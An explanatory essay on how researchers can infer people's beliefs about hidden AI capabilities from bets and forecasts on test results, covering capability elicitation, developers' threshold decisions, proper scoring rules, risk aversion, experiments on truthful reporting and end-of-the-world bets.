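# Measuring what people believe about hidden AI capabilities from their bets and forecasts on test results

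## Credences, hidden capabilities and test results

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected computer system. The people who decide whether to release a model want to know what it could do for a determined person who got hold of it. Test scores don't measure this directly, so these decision-makers act on their beliefs about the model, which makes those beliefs worth measuring. One way to measure a belief is to see how its holder would bet. But a bet on whether a model "has" an ability could never be settled, because nobody can observe the ability directly. Researchers therefore ask people to bet on or forecast things that anyone can check afterwards, mostly test results, and then try to infer what those people believe about the ability itself.

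A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.3 that a model can do a task thinks it probably can't, but wouldn't be very surprised if it could. Two careful people who have read the same test report may hold different credences. A *latent capability*, written θ, is what a model can do, which people never observe directly but infer from the model's behaviour. An *evaluation result*, written y, is the recorded outcome of a test of the model, such as a pass, a score or a success rate over many trials.

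### Why a failed test settles so little

It is tempting to treat y as a slightly blurry reading of θ. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers do this routinely without stating the theory behind it. The theory is an old one from psychometrics, the statistics of human testing, and in its simplest form it amounts to

y = θ + ε,

where the error ε averages out to zero and has nothing to do with how able the test-taker is. If that were right, repetition would cure everything: run the test often enough and the average closes in on θ. Jo and Wilson hold that current AI systems break the assumption systematically. A model's answers shift with the phrasing of the question, with settings such as the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into each word), and with whatever else is in its context. They add a term for each:

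y = θ + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + ε.

Repeating the same test shrinks only ε. A model that fails because of a clumsy prompt may well keep failing under that prompt, and a thousand runs then give a very precise estimate of its success rate with that prompt rather than of its capability.

Many of these shifts lower scores. For example, the model may refuse a task because it sounds harmful, a bug may cut off half the instructions, or a tool the task requires may not work. *Capability elicitation* means removing such obstacles to get a model to show the most it can do. Testers do this with better prompts, further training and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps.

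*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much a model's score can depend on how it is tested. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. A project named Naptime then put the same model into new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

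Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a capability but never an upper one. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, while a failure may only reflect the limits of the testers. This seems right as a point about proof, but they also hold that failures don't give strong evidence of absence, which is too sweeping. A failure after months of skilled effort ought to lower anyone's credence more than a failure after one afternoon. They themselves allow that, where the worry is human misuse, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the capability. The lower bound is also limited, because it covers only the task the model did. If that task is a stand-in, any claim about the real task also assumes that success carries over.

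"Elicitation" has two meanings in this subject. *Capability elicitation* is getting a model to show what it can do, and it fails when the model could have done more than it did. *Belief elicitation* is getting a person to reveal a credence, by asking her or by offering rewards, and it fails when she reports something other than what she thinks. A bet on a test result involves both. Someone who bets that a model will fail a test may think the model lacks the capability, or may think the testers won't get the model to show it.

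### A decision without a decisive test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently had to make a decision of this kind. Its *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a known kind of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It meets the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new kind.

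Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats this model as though it does. CB-2 was harder to judge because the evidence was mixed. In one automated test, the model had to predict the function of RNA sequences and design new ones. Its predictions beat the 90th-percentile score among 57 skilled people who had attempted the same task. Anthropic regards that test as a necessary but insufficient indicator, so even a high score could not settle whether the model passes CB-2. In a separate exercise, teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model.

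Other results looked much less alarming. Biology experts who worked through weapons scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none put it at the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas and that some of the figures it stated confidently were guesses. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0.

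Eliciting the model's capabilities was difficult throughout. The model tended to refuse this sort of request, so most participants used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse. Anthropic suspects that this version shows the weaknesses more strongly than the final one, and accepts that this modestly lowers its confidence. It also describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "a challenging and error-prone process, even for expert researchers".

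Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It still restricted access to the riskier kinds of biology research, with the same expanded safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5. In June it had already called the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that people run by hand. In November Anthropic also left the successor, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but describes such assessments as "a function of vibes" and reasonably asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The version for general use still has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's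 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A developer can consistently judge a capability absent and still guard against it. Suppose safeguards cost C and would entirely prevent a loss L that would otherwise occur if the capability is real. They are worth having whenever the credence p in the capability satisfies pL > C, or p > C/L. In an invented example where L is twenty times C, any credence above 0.05 is enough. Delaying the release might cost far more, say a third of L, and would then require a credence above 0.33. People could describe a credence of either 0.05 or 0.4 as "some uncertainty", but the best action changes between the two. The verdict "does not cross the threshold" does not report the credence, which is needed to choose the best action.

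Further testing can sometimes settle whether a model has a hidden capability, but it is easier to show that the capability is present than that it is absent. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", its framework's threshold for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Before it knew whether Astra met the threshold, the company tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Less than four weeks later, it had concluded that Astra does meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.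 If Astra had failed at those tasks, OpenAI's credence that it met the threshold would have been somewhat lower, but the company still could not have ruled it out.

### From a bet to a belief about the capability

Suppose a forecaster assigns a credence of 0.3 to a model having a dangerous capability. For simplicity, assume the model either has the capability (θ = 1) or lacks it (θ = 0). She thinks the model will pass an upcoming pass-or-fail test with probability 0.8 if it has the capability and 0.1 if it doesn't. These two numbers are her *likelihoods*, the probability of each evaluation result at each level of capability. She allows a 0.2 probability that a capable model will fail because of refusals, bad prompts or other weak capability elicitation, and a 0.1 probability that an incapable model will pass through a lucky guess or a shortcut. Jo and Wilson describe a family of psychometric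 models with this structure, in which these are called the slip and guess probabilities.

Her credence in a pass follows by adding up the two ways it could happen:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

The full set of possibilities, as she sees them before the test, looks like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Model lacks the capability | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
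| Total | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

If the model fails the test, the middle column of the table applies, and her credence in the capability should drop from 0.3 to 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09. That is still above 0.05, the threshold at which the cheap safeguards in the earlier calculation were worth their cost. If she trusted the testers less and gave a capable model only an even chance of passing, her credence after a failure would be 0.15/0.78, or about 0.19.

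A researcher who wants to know what she believes can see how she bets but not this table, so he has to make two inferences.

The first inference is from her bet to her credence in the result. If a ticket pays 1 when the model passes, and she is equally willing to buy or sell it at 0.31, he infers that her credence in a pass is 0.31. He assumes that the price reflects only how likely she thinks a pass is, and not, for example, a dislike of risk or a stake in the company that developed the model.

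The second inference goes from her credence in the result to her credence in the capability. Write q for her credence in a pass, p for her credence in the capability, and a and b for the probabilities of a pass with and without it. Then q = pa + (1 − p)b, and, provided a and b differ,

p = (q − b)/(a − b) = (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.3.

So he recovers the 0.3 she started with, but only because he uses her values of a and b. Many other combinations of credence and likelihoods would also produce a price of 0.31. Even if he knew how often capable models actually pass this test, he shouldn't use that rate if she had a different one in mind, because he is trying to find out what she believes, not what she ought to believe.

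The two of them must also mean the same thing by "the capability". Jo and Wilson point out that if θ is simply average performance, two models with the same accuracy are equally able, whereas under item response theory, a psychometric approach that accounts for differences between the questions, they can have different abilities. People can also interpret the wording of a threshold like CB-2 differently. Two biologists could agree about every answer the model will give and still disagree on whether it "functionally" replaces a specialist.

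### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose both inferences succeed, and the researcher correctly finds that the forecaster's credence in the capability is 0.3. Whether he has also learned anything about the model depends on how good her judgement is.

*Fidelity* is how closely an elicited number matches the credence a person holds. *Accuracy* is how closely a credence or forecast matches what turns out to be true. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose a biologist has a credence of 0.02 that a model could help design a new pathogen, and her bets reveal 0.02. If the model can do it, the measurement has perfect fidelity but her credence is very inaccurate. Suppose instead that an employee of the developer has a credence of 0.31 that the model will pass a test, but announces 0.9 because he wants his colleagues to take the risk seriously. If the model passes, his forecast is much more accurate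 than 0.31 would have been, even though it misreports what he believed.

Comparing forecasts with results therefore tests their accuracy, and a person can do well on that test with numbers she never believed. Testing their fidelity would require comparing them with her actual credence, which other people can't observe any more than they can observe θ. The same problem arises with the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1. The expert who gave it 0 and the two who found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague may have had opposite opinions of the model, or they may have had similar opinions and read the scale differently. We can't tell which from their ratings alone, and even learning later that the model was dangerous would only show whose rating was closer to the truth.

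## Betting prices and scoring rules as measures of belief

The first inference, from the forecaster's price of 0.31 to her credence in a pass, rests on reasoning that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his essay "Truth and Probability", and to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In de Finetti's form of a bet, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the buyer pays qS for a ticket worth S if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The number q is the *betting quotient*, and when S is 1 it is simply the price. A buyer whose credence is p expects to gain

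p(S − qS) − (1 − p)qS = (p − q)S.

Someone who cares only about expected money will therefore buy at any price q below p and sell at any price above p. Her fair price, at which she is equally willing to buy or sell, is p.

### Does a price reveal a belief or constitute it?

De Finetti identified credences with betting quotients. On his view, a forecaster's betting price can't misstate her degree of confidence, because the two are the same by definition. A more modest view is that a credence is a state of mind that affects her bets, but also what she says, what precautions she takes and how surprised she is later. Her bets are then evidence of her credence, and may be misleading.

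A person's betting price seems to be distinct from her confidence. Suppose someone must post a price on a mathematical statement that she knows is either provable or refutable, but she has no idea which, and an opponent then chooses which side of the bet to take. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees her a loss against an opponent who knows the answer, so she may do better to gamble on 0 or 1, even though it is reasonable for her to be about half confident in the statement. A defender of de Finetti, who equated confidence with betting price, could reply that only bets under ideal conditions count. But it is hard to define those conditions except as the ones in which her price matches her confidence.

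Ramsey and de Finetti connected betting with the laws of probability. Suppose the forecaster prices the ticket on a pass at 0.31 and a ticket on a failure at 0.60. Someone can buy both from her for 0.91, and she must pay out 1 whatever the result, a sure loss of 0.09. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. The Dutch book theorem states that whenever a person's betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the quotients obey the axioms, given some limits on which bets count.

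The theorem is only about prices. It is often taken to prove that rational credences must obey the laws of probability, but that conclusion also requires the premise that people should be willing to bet at their credences, which the mathematical example makes doubtful. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone will lose money, since the forecaster can decline to bet, and an opponent who took the wrong sides would give her a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". Prices can be safe from a Dutch book and still be inaccurate, such as 0.99 on a pass and 0.01 on a failure when the model has no chance of passing. If the forecaster's two prices don't add up to 1, the researcher can conclude that they aren't both the credences of someone who obeys the axioms, but prices that do add up to 1 may still both misstate what the forecaster thinks.

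A person asked for a price may also have a reason to misstate it. If she expects to buy, she has a reason to name a low price, and if she expects to sell, a high one. The usual remedy is to let the other party choose whether to buy or sell at the price she names. If she values a ticket at 0.31 but names 0.40, he can sell it to her for more than she thinks it is worth. But if she can guess which side he will take, she can still gain by misstating her value.

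### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* removes the opponent. The forecaster reports a number r, the test takes place, and a formula fixes her payment. Write x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a failure. The best-known formula, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the quadratic score

1 − (r − x)².

If her credence is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

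Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so her expected payment is highest when she reports her true credence. A payment formula with this property, such as the quadratic score, is called a *proper scoring rule*.

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the researcher instead pays 1 − |r − x|, the penalty equals the size of the error, and the expected payment is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which is linear in r. With p = 0.31, the expected payment falls as r rises, so she does best by reporting 0, and the researcher learns only that she thinks a pass is less likely than a failure.

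The last term of the quadratic formula also shows that a moderate misreport reduces a forecaster's expected payment only slightly. Someone who believes the probability is 0.31 but reports 0.41 gives up 0.01 in expectation, or one cent if the maximum payment is a dollar.

The *logarithmic score* pays ln r if the model passes and ln(1 − r) if it fails. (These numbers are negative, so the researcher would add a fixed sum.) The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p. This rule penalises some errors much more heavily than the quadratic score does, and the two differ most on unlikely events. If someone with a credence of 0.05 reports 0.001, she loses only 0.0024 in expectation under the quadratic score but about 0.15 under the logarithmic one. With a misreport of the same size near 0.5, she loses about 0.005 under the logarithmic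 score. For dangerous capabilities that most people consider unlikely, the logarithmic score therefore gives a much stronger reason not to round down to almost zero. However, the penalty has no limit, so a report of 0 followed by a pass would mean an infinite loss.

Infinitely many other rules are proper. *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of lecture slides, explains a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that describes them all. Each report amounts to a bet whose expected value is a straight line when plotted against the person's credence. A rule is proper exactly when these lines are tangents to a convex curve, so that each bet is best at the credence where its line touches the curve.

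### What risk aversion does to the report

All of this assumes that the forecaster maximises expected money, but most people also dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who is 75% sure that a project will succeed and is paid 100 times his quadratic score. If he reports 0.75, he receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If he reports 0.5, he receives 75 for certain, so he will report 0.5 instead of 0.75 if he is cautious enough.

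A less cautious person will move only part of the way. Suppose the forecaster values an amount of money at its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and treats the payment as all the money she has. She then chooses r to maximise

p√(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)√(1 − r²).

For a credence of 0.3 the best report is about 0.35. The distortion is proportionally much larger for small credences:

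| Credence | Best report with square-root utility |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who thinks an event has a 2% chance would report nearly three times that. The error also affects the second inference, from the forecaster's belief about the test result to her belief about the capability. A forecaster whose credence in a pass is 0.31 would report about 0.355, and the researcher's formula would then put her credence in the capability at 0.36 rather than 0.30.

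Square-root utility over the payment alone is an extreme assumption, since a person with savings should hardly care about the risk in a prize of a few dollars. Researchers can therefore reduce the distortion by keeping payments small, although this also shrinks the reward for honesty. If they know that a forecaster values money at its square root, they can pay her the square of the quadratic score, so that the payment's value to her equals the score. They can also keep the scoring rule and correct the answers. The economist Theo Offerman and colleagues ask people to report probabilities they have already been told, measure how far the reports differ from those probabilities, and adjust the other reports to match.

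Liu and Saona's own contribution is for people whose utility for an amount z is −e^(−θz), where θ measures how risk-averse they are. They prove that a rule is proper for such a person exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs) are tangent lines to a positive concave function. One rule that fits their condition pays

s = −(1/θ) ln[e^(−θ) + (1 − e^(−θ))(r − x)²],

which runs from 0 for the worst possible report to 1 for a perfect one. Her utility then falls in a straight line with the squared error, so she again does best by reporting her credence. The researcher has to know θ to write the formula, though. Liu and Saona also worked out which rules are proper for every θ at once. Apart from some extra freedom at reports of exactly 0 or 1, these rules either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a smaller one if it doesn't. A researcher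 who knows nothing about her attitude to risk can therefore learn, from fixed money payments, only which side of 0.5 she is on. For a danger that nearly everyone thinks improbable, that is next to useless.

Forecasters often have to do some work to form a considered opinion. Liu and Saona also ask which proper rule gives them the strongest incentive to do that work when payments have an upper limit. With two outcomes, one such rule treats all reports below the forecaster's starting credence alike, and all reports above it alike. If she starts at 0.2, the rule rewards her for finding out whether the chance is higher or lower, but gives her no strict reason to report 0.31 rather than 0.4. The rule that best motivates someone to investigate may therefore be poor at measuring what she concludes.

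### Paying in chances of a prize

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown risk attitudes by fixing the prize and varying only the chance of winning it. In a *price list*, as Healy describes it, the forecaster makes a series of choices between two ways of winning the same $8:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if the model passes | $8 with probability 1% |
| 2 | $8 if the model passes | $8 with probability 2% |
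| … | … | … |
| 100 | $8 if the model passes | $8 with probability 100% |

With a credence of 0.31, she should prefer the bet in the first 30 rows and the lottery from row 32 onwards, so her switching point gives her credence to within a percentage point. After she has chosen, a random draw picks one row to count. If she misreports by taking the bet through row 40, she has only a 31% chance of the prize in rows 32 to 40, where the lottery offers a better one, and she gains nothing in the other rows. Risk aversion doesn't matter, because both options offer the same prize and a higher chance of it is always better. Healy's *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* recommends allowing only one switching point and having people type in a number, which fills in the list for them.

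The *binarized scoring rule* applies the same idea to a score. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) pay a person a fixed prize if her prediction error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize or nothing otherwise. If she reports r, the outcome is x, the error is squared, and the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, her chance of winning is 1 − (r − x)². Since she can only win or lose, she does best by maximising her overall chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports came closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic score.

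The binarized rule assumes that the forecaster combines her uncertainty about the test with the known odds of the prize draw into a single probability. Healy regards the experimental evidence that people do this as mostly negative, though more favourable for scoring rules. The price list assumes only that she doesn't pick the option she likes less in any row. Both methods also assume that she values the prize equally whether the model passes or fails. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that all the standard mechanisms rely on this assumption.

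### Whether people report truthfully

In a laboratory, an experimenter can come close to checking reports against credences by telling people a probability and asking them to report it back. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule this way with students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen and learned the chance that the computer would select the red one, such as two in ten. They then stated how likely it was that the selected urn was red, with an $8 prize at stake, and revised their answers after seeing balls drawn from that urn. The first answer needed no calculation, and Danz and colleagues counted any first answer other than the stated chance as a false report. Each student completed ten rounds, and about 60 students took part in each version of the experiment.

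In the main version, the instructions described the payment rule, the screen displayed the chance of winning for every possible answer, and the students were told, truthfully, that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning. Still, 41.5% of the first answers were false, and 85% of the students gave at least one false answer. False answers were off by about 17 percentage points on average, so most weren't misclicks. Only about a quarter of answers were false when the stated chance was 50%, but more than half were at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. Most of the errors at those values were towards 50%.

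Danz and colleagues then varied what the students knew about the payments:

| What the students knew about the payments | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without the chances of winning | 24.5% | 27.8% |
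| Only that honesty gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students reported most truthfully when they knew least about their incentives. In another version of the experiment, they started without the details but saw after each round what chance of winning their answers had given them. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, so the same people became less truthful as they learned how the payments worked.

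The chances on the screen help to explain this. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% instead lowers the first chance by five percentage points and raises the second by fifteen. His overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, and he has to do some arithmetic to notice the drop. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose between such pairs of chances, without mentioning beliefs, and most didn't choose the theoretically best pair. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, because students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict them. Replacing the binarized rule with the plain quadratic score produced much the same pattern, with 39.2% false reports when people had the details and 25.6% when they didn't.

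Switching to another proper rule would not remove the temptation. Healy shows that under any smooth proper rule, a small step away from the true credence p changes the payments for the two outcomes in the ratio (1 − p) to p. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.05 and reports slightly more than this, she gains 19 times as much if the event happens as she loses if it doesn't. Danz and colleagues tested no chance below 20%, so their results don't show what people do at 5% or 1%. But the pull was stronger at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%, which is a bad sign for measuring credences in rare dangers.

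These distortions can change a study's conclusions. In a well-known experiment on competition, men were more confident of coming first in a group of four than women who performed equally well. When Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment, the gap in stated confidence was 15 percentage points when participants weren't given details of the payments, but only 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they were.

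Hiding the payment formula is an uncomfortable solution, because the formula was supposed to make people honest. It may also work less well on professionals with real money at stake. Only one of the 60 students who could have asked for the details afterwards did so, while an experienced forecaster would probably look them up beforehand. Danz and colleagues suggest asking a coarser question with a clearer reward, such as whether a belief is above or below some cut-off. That would suit many decisions about AI models, where the best action changes only at a particular credence. A single row of the price list is enough to answer such a question. If a forecaster prefers a 5% lottery to a bet on the event, her credence in the event is below 0.05.

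### Paid and unpaid reports

If people can report honestly without seeing how the payment works, they may not need the payment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared unpaid answers with two paid methods, the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism. The BDM mechanism is similar to the price list, but each person names her switching point directly. The paid methods took more time and effort and produced no clear gain in accuracy. Errors were systematically larger with the binarized rule than with unpaid answers, and somewhat larger with the BDM mechanism. People who were good at reasoning about probability did better with the BDM mechanism but no better with the binarized rule.

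Paying people for accuracy can help when they have to work out what they think. Rholes and Wabitsch (2024) studied expectations of inflation, which most people have never thought about carefully. Payment lowered the upward bias in their answers by 3.4 percentage points and reduced disagreement by a third. The paid answers also predicted people's spending better, which suggests these answers were closer to the beliefs people act on.

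The two findings are compatible. In the online comparison, the experimenters had already given people the information they needed, so extra effort could improve little and a complicated payment could do harm. In forecasting inflation, effort could improve the answer a great deal. Forecasting whether an AI model will pass a test is probably more like forecasting inflation, so some reward for accuracy is likely to be worthwhile. But a forecaster who reads up on the test because she is paid may change her credence, and the researcher then measures a belief that the payment helped to create.

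Even a good payment doesn't protect against the wording of the question. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked 101 people how likely they were to rank first in a group of four, with the same incentives for everyone. Those who divided the probability between "first" and "not first" gave themselves a 38% chance on average. Those who divided it among all four ranks gave themselves 22%. Zihlmann's explanation is that people report a mixture,

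report = (1 − α) × belief + α × default,

where the default spreads the probability evenly over the categories on offer. That is 50% with two categories and 25% with four. The reports differed by 16 points and the defaults by 25, which makes α about 0.64. Working backwards from either group's average then gives a belief of about 17%, so these people were less confident than either set of answers suggested.

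The two groups agree on 17% only because Zihlmann's method sets α to the value that makes them agree, so the match is no evidence for the correction. The correction has better support from four datasets, including sports betting and official inflation surveys, in which the corrected numbers predicted both outcomes and people's own choices better than the paid reports did. The same effect could easily arise with AI tests. A forecaster who divides her probability between "pass" and "fail" starts from a default of 50% for a pass. If the researcher instead offers five score bands and only the top one counts as a pass, the default is 20%, and she may report a much lower chance of the same result.

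## When a bet does not show what the bettor believes

The price a forecaster names for a bet can differ from her credence even if she obeys the laws of probability, is indifferent to risk and understands the question as the researcher meant it. This happens if a dollar is worth more or less to her when the claim is true than when it is false, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. It also happens if offering or making the bet changes her credence or the chance of the event, which philosophers call *interference*.

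### One set of choices, many credences

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane illustrated the first problem with exchange rates. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow. A trader can choose one of three tickets, each of which pays a dollar at a different one of these rates, and she likes all three equally. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate concludes that her credence in each rate is 1/3.

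A second analyst keeps his accounts in yen. To him, the tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, her indifference means that 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃, which gives different credences:

| Tomorrow's rate | Ticket in dollars | Ticket in yen | Credence if dollars keep their value | Credence if yen keep their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 1 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
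| 125 yen | 1 | 125 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 150 yen | 1 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

More bets won't settle the disagreement, because every bet in dollars is also a bet in yen. Knowing that the trader lives and shops in Ohio might help, but that is a fact about what she wants money for, and her choices between tickets don't reveal it.

The example is a case of a general result. Suppose a person has credence μ(s) in each possible state of the world s, and an amount x is worth uₛ(x) to her in that state. She ranks bets by adding up μ(s)uₛ(x) over the states. Now replace her credences with any others, μ′(s), and rescale the utilities to compensate:

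u′ₛ = [μ(s)/μ′(s)] uₛ.

Each product μ′(s)u′ₛ equals the old μ(s)uₛ, so the bettor ranks all possible bets the same way. The two sets of credences need only agree on which states are impossible, since rescaling cannot turn zero into a positive number. Her choices between bets alone therefore show at most which states she rules out.

Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, knew about this problem. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), he admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that it was serious, but was "willing to live with it" for want of a better theory. Some theorists have argued that there is nothing to solve, because all the rival pairs of credences and utilities predict the same bets. That is a fair answer if the aim is to predict bets, but Tsakas points out that people often want an expert's belief to help them make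 their own decision, as when an investor asks a property expert about house prices. Officials who ask forecasters about a dangerous model want their beliefs for the same reason.

### How far the price moves

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a claim is true. Write c for the forecaster's credence in the claim, and suppose a dollar is worth λ times as much to her if the claim is true as if it is false. If she buys at price q, she gains 1 − q when the claim is true, and each of those dollars is worth λ. When it is false she loses q. The price is fair when cλ(1 − q) = (1 − c)q, or

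q/(1 − q) = λ × c/(1 − c).

Let the claim be that a model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe, and ignore for the moment that nobody could settle the bet. The forecaster's credence is 0.3. If the claim is true, she expects so much disruption that a dollar will do only half as much for her, so λ = 0.5. Her fair price is then 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A researcher who sees only the price can't tell her apart from several other people:

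| Value of a dollar if the claim is true (λ) | Credence that gives a price of about 0.18 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 |

The difference can change a decision. In the earlier example, a costly delay to a model's release was worthwhile at any credence above 0.33. With λ = 0.5, a bettor whose credence is 0.4 names a price of 0.25. An official who mistakes that price for the bettor's credence will release a model that the bettor thinks is dangerous enough to delay.

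Only the value of an *extra* dollar matters. The forecaster may dread the claim being true, but if another dollar would be just as useful to her either way, her price still equals her credence. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) makes this point formally. Adding a fixed amount to her utility in one state does not change the credences inferred from her bets.

Better payment formulas don't help. Tsakas shows that under the quadratic score, the best report r satisfies the same equation, with r in place of q. Paying in chances of a prize doesn't help either. With c = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the bet is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the prize's normal value to the forecaster. A lottery that wins with probability x is worth x(0.15 + 0.7) = 0.85x, so she again switches between them at x = 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18. Tsakas also gives a short argument that covers every such method. Each method offers a menu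 of bets, and two people with different credences can rank all bets identically. They would then choose the same bet, so at least one must be misreporting.

Small payments reduce the effect of risk aversion, but they do not change λ. A risk-averse person can also acquire a λ from her other holdings. Suppose an employee of the developer holds most of her savings in its shares, values her total wealth at its square root, and expects to lose half of it if the model passes a test for dangerous capabilities, because the company would have to delay the release. An extra dollar is then worth √2, or about 1.4, times as much to her after a pass. With a credence of 0.3 in a pass, she would pay up to 0.38 for a small ticket as insurance, and would look more worried about the model than she is. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who makes the same objection to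 the slogan that a bet is "a tax on bullshit". He argues that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns.

If an outsider owns no shares, her bet on a test result is much easier to interpret than her bet on a catastrophe. A dollar will buy her the same groceries whether or not the model passes, so her λ for the pass should be close to 1, even if her λ for the harm that the model might later do is close to zero.

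### Bets on the end of the world

If the claim is that AI will kill everyone, λ is zero, and the formula gives a price of zero at every credence below 1, because nobody could spend the winnings. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, were still able to bet by having Caplan, the doubter, pay first. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he gave Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 and expects $500 back.

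A bet in which someone takes $100 now and promises to pay $200 later has the same terms as a loan, so accepting it does not show that he thinks there is at least an even chance he will never have to pay. The 2017 wager doubles the money over 13 years, which is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan himself calls it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

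Suppose Caplan could have earned 2% a year elsewhere. His $100 would have grown to about $129, so the bet was worth making if (1 − c) × 200 > 129, which means his credence in doom, c, was below about 0.35. Someone who thought there was a one-in-three chance of extinction could therefore have taken Caplan's side. Caplan's credence is evidently far lower, but we know that from his statements rather than from the bet. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2%, he would have done better with a loan whatever he believed, since he would owe $129 instead of $200 if the world survived, and nobody would collect if it didn't.

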